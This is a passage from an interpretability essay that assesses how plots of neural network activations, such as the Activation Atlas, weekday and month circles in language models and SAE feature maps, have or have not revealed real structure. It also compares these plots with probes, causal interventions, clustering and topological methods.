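Here g is the gradient of the class's score, which measures how fast the score rises as each number in h increases. To compare two classes, they plotted the difference between the two contributions horizontally and used t-SNE for the vertical position. In a comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one picture resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same detector for the stitching as for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

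To test this, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's classification changed to great white shark. With a larger baseball, it changed to baseball. They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images from the relevant class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two in five images, or one in two with the best patch size and corner for each image. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, because any patch might change the classification just by covering part of the original object.

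These edits confirm a real flaw in the network without relying on UMAP or t-SNE. It is less clear how much the layout contributed. The horizontal axis showed a calculated quantity, so sorting a list by it might have found the same activation. The generated pictures were essential, though, because nobody could recognise a baseball from 512 numbers. Carter and colleagues accept that another method would probably be better for finding such patches systematically, but point out that the atlas revealed them before anyone knew to look for them.

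Other observations from the atlas are less certain. Carter and colleagues traced paths along which the number of fruits or people seemed to grow, but they drew them on the finished UMAP layout and didn't know what the paths looked like in the original activation space.

### Circles among the features of a sparse autoencoder

Later researchers have often plotted the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of raw activations. This is a separate network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. From an activation vector x, it computes

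f = ReLU(Ex), x ≈ Df

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and f lists the strength of each direction. Training adjusts E and D to keep both the squared error |x − Df|² and the number of nonzero strengths small. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it corresponds to one property of the input.

Representing a circular property takes more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with ten directions on artificial points around a circle. The directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active for any one point. A circle in a language model should therefore appear as a group of features with similar directions.

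They looked for such groups in two models. In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500, and in Mistral 7B they inspected roughly 2,000 of 2,700 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors using only its features and plotted the leading principal components. They found five clear circles among the roughly 2,500 clusters they inspected. The days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle in calendar order in both models, and the years of the 20th century formed one in GPT-2.

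Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with questions such as what day is two days from Monday. They numbered the days α from 0 to 6 and found the linear map that best sends each activation vector to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

For each question, they moved the vector to a different day's point in the circle's plane and replaced everything outside that plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. The plane from the clustered features, which was found without these questions, worked nearly as well. The circle therefore encodes the day named in the question. But GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a clear circle and still be unable to calculate with it.

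### How the model adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. A plot of activations that shows the months in a circle suggests a different method, in which the model moves six steps around the circle.

They located small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. When they copied the contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the contents from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. At this stage the model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March and would be the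 same point on a circle of twelve months.

The sum appeared at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25. In this model, the circle for the answer seems to appear after the addition and play no part in it. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which showed that a circle carries the starting day but did not show how the model adds to it. Engels and colleagues had also seen a circle for the answer in Mistral's late layers, and suggested that models may calculate with trigonometry. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral, so Mistral may still calculate this way.

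### A ring or seven separate points

The weekday plot also seems to show a continuous ring, and researchers have disagreed about whether the space between the days means anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth curves through the average activation vectors for days, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted similar curves to the model's output probabilities and compared distances between the same pairs of points.

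| Concept | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The highest correlations are less impressive than they look. If two open curves pass through the same items in the same order, with fairly even steps, the distances between items along one curve are nearly proportional to those along the other.

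The interventions are better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the weekday curve, the model's probabilities shifted through the days in order. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the probabilities jumped between days that weren't adjacent. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre, so it wouldn't be much closer to one day than another.

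In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that this smooth change came from intervening at layer 28, close to the output. When they moved activations around the same kind of curve at layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Small changes at layer 2 also had the weakest effect on layer 28 at the seven days. These areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

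Engels and colleagues plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" and found that they landed slightly towards Sunday, as if the ring also encoded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but the largest for a clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about rainy or dusty weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by about a minute at most, while an equally large step outside the plot's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model represented the time of day almost entirely in directions that the weekday plot left out.

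A plot of ordinary web text could have suggested the opposite conclusion. In excerpts of 16 word pieces that ended with the name of a day, the points for each day scattered into the gaps around the ring. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted the points for all seven days together.

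Their evidence is strong for the times and sentences they tested, but the concept they studied has only seven names. Concepts that vary continuously, such as age and colour, may behave differently. The sensitivity measurements are also hard to interpret, because researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that a model normally produces.

### The curve of character counts

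Gurnee and colleagues found their curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku by starting with a diagram of how features influence one another in a single prompt, rather than with a cloud of points. The counting features had overlapping ranges, which suggested that they were pieces of a curve. The researchers plotted the average activations only after noticing this.

The curve occupies six dimensions, so Gurnee and colleagues drew it as two three-dimensional plots. They also made a table with a cell for every pair of counts, coloured by how similar the two vectors are. The vectors are similar for neighbouring counts, opposed for more distant ones, and similar again for counts still further apart. This pattern appears as stripes in the table, which represents the angles between the vectors without a projection, and it accounts for the ripples in the plots. An artificial model that packed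 many points on a curve into few dimensions produced the same pattern.

Another plot helped explain how the model detects the end of a line. It showed the directions for character count and line width before and after an attention head, which moves information between tokens, transformed them. Before the transformation, the two sets of directions were only loosely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each line width was almost perfectly aligned with a slightly smaller character count, so the head can detect that a line is nearly full, whatever its width.

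The researchers substituted one count for another, and they also erased the entire six-dimensional subspace. The erasure greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

### Maps of features

Autoencoders can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often ask a language model to label each one from examples of text that activate it. In *VISTA*, White (2024) drew maps to check three such labels for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. For each feature, White took the 4,000 of 200,000 captions that activated it most, arranged them with UMAP, and used an image generator to illustrate each region of the map.

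One feature had a label about muscles, and part of its map showed muscular figures. But about 40% of the captions were grouped around words beginning with M, such as "mustache" and "mystic", and had nothing to do with muscles. Another feature had a label about legal and financial obligations. Its map contained many paired descriptions, such as "sunset or sunrise", but nothing about finance.

About 32% of each caption's 200 nearest neighbours on the muscle map were also among its 200 nearest in the data, compared with 5% expected by chance. The map is therefore a poor guide to individual neighbours, but anyone can check what the captions have in common by reading them. White did not test whether M-words activate the feature in other contexts. A simple first step would be to compare how often M-words appear in the top 4,000 captions and in all 200,000. The label about obligations may also be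 accurate for the text it came from, since image captions rarely mention debt.

Other maps show the features themselves, with one dot for each direction in the dictionary. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* uses them to argue that a list of features is an incomplete explanation of a model's activations. UMAP plots of the feature directions have rich structure that people can explore for hours. They should look random if it didn't matter where the model placed the directions, as long as they were nearly perpendicular.

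The clumps alone prove little, since UMAP can create them. Finding related meanings among neighbouring features is more significant, because UMAP isn't given the features' descriptions. Researchers can check for this without a map by comparing the descriptions of features with similar directions in the full space.

### What the successful plots had in common

The plots of weekdays, months and character counts all showed a small subspace that the researchers had already chosen, by clustering features or by averaging the activations for each value. The shapes had only one intrinsic dimension. Each point had a known value, so colour could show whether the points were in order. The researchers then changed the activations and found that the model's answers changed as expected.

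The Activation Atlas met few of these conditions. It displayed a million varied activations, each with hundreds of dimensions, but replaced the dots with recognisable pictures. Its most useful comparison also had one axis with a definite meaning.

Choosing a subspace and a variable in advance makes a plot easier to read, but makes it less likely to reveal something unexpected. Someone who averages the activations for each count from 1 to 150 already suspects that the count matters, so the plot can mainly show how the model arranges the counts. Averaging also hides the spread of individual points, as the weekday example from web text showed.

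### The objection that people find only what they can see

Flat shapes are the easiest to see in flat plots. Apollo Research suspects a streetlight effect, in which researchers find structures mainly where it is easiest to look. The weekday circle fits in two dimensions, and earlier work on small networks had led researchers to expect circles. Many other structures may exist that nobody would recognise in a flat plot.

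If points evenly cover the surface of a hollow sphere in four dimensions, their projection onto any plane is an evenly filled disc, so no flat projection would suggest that the middle is empty.

Chance is a poor explanation for circles whose points are in calendar order, even though they were found by searching many plots. A comment on *SAE feature geometry* by an author of the circles paper says that the search involved thousands of panels and that most clusters were not obviously interesting. Seven days can be arranged around a loop in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, and twelve months in almost 20 million. Very few clusters contain all twelve months, so even thousands of panels would be unlikely to produce the correct order by luck.

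Another commenter replied that circles are the natural way to represent addition on a repeating cycle, so they should appear whether or not people expect them. This explains why researchers find circles, but it doesn't explain why they find so little else.

Engels and colleagues also developed two automatic scores for shapes that don't break down into simpler parts. Combined, the scores ranked the weekdays 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th among GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, so someone who inspected only the top 30 would have found all three. But a different way of combining the scores moved the months down to 105th. The scores also came from flat projections.

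None of these replies shows that researchers have found most of the important shapes. The author who described the search acknowledged that there might be interesting structure that isn't obvious from PCA plots. Gurnee and colleagues did find a curve in six dimensions, but that was because they had already inferred from its features what to plot.

### Structure that the usual plots hid

Even a flat circle can be hard to find with PCA. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues studied, the first principal component usually measured how strongly the features were active. The circles were clearest in the second and third components, so a standard plot of the first two would have shown them poorly. According to another comment on the Apollo post, the order of the weekdays was also much less obvious when PCA was applied to the directions of the weekday features than when it was applied to the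 activations rebuilt from those features.

The circle for the answer in Mistral was harder to see. At layer 25, the leading components showed no obvious pattern for the answer, because the starting day and the number of days to add also affected the activations. Engels and colleagues used regression to predict each activation vector from those two inputs, then subtracted the prediction. A plot of the remainder showed a very clear circle, but they had to know which two influences to remove.

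Subtraction also found the "cheese vector", which the hand-coloured maze pictures missed.

### Methods that need no picture

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from activations. Probes use every dimension and give a measurable error, but the researcher has to choose the right quantity. To test whether they needed the diagram of features, Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without looking at it, and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. The diagram helped them find the right quantities.

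Causal searches, such as the one by Feucht and colleagues, can establish what a subspace does. They start from a hypothesis, because the researcher must predict how swapping the contents of two prompts should change the answer.

Clustering needs less advance knowledge. It narrowed the search for circles from tens of thousands of features to a few thousand groups before anyone looked at a plot. Another commenter on the Apollo post found that hierarchical clustering gave insights that UMAP did not into how features are related. But clusters of features depend on what the autoencoder has learned. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analysed a mathematical model in which curved structures can make an autoencoder learn far fewer features than its dictionary has room for. Such an autoencoder may use many directions for one curve and miss other properties entirely.

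Topological methods calculate whether data contain loops and cavities. A common version links all points closer than a chosen distance, fills in every triangle whose corners are all linked, and records the range of distances over which each loop persists. In principle, similar calculations in higher dimensions could detect the hollow four-dimensional sphere that every flat plot hides. But a loop doesn't prove that the points come from a continuous ring. Seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 produce a loop that persists from a distance of 0.87 to 1.95, so this method alone couldn't settle the disagreement about weekdays.

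Labelling thousands of features with a language model takes far less work than having people inspect maps of them. Each of White's maps took a few hours on one processor. At three hours each, mapping all 16,000 features would take about five and a half years, although most of that time presumably goes into generating the pictures. It makes sense to label all the features first, then map the ones that matter most.

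Some tools combine pictures with measurements. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen) places a scatterplot of image activations beside a numerical comparison of their overlap. If two kinds of shark seem to merge in the scatterplot, the user can check whether the measured overlap is also high. Searches for a view that separates labelled groups still need the shuffled-label control, with or without a plot.

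Plots let people notice things that nobody thought to measure, such as the baseball and the M-words. In Mistral's weekday circle, Engels and colleagues noticed an extra group for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. On the circle of months, "winter" appeared between December and January. Gupta and colleagues later searched web text for activations between the days, but they used only excerpts that ended with the name of a day or, for comparison, another capitalised word. That would normally have left out "weekend", so the earlier plot still gives researchers something to test.
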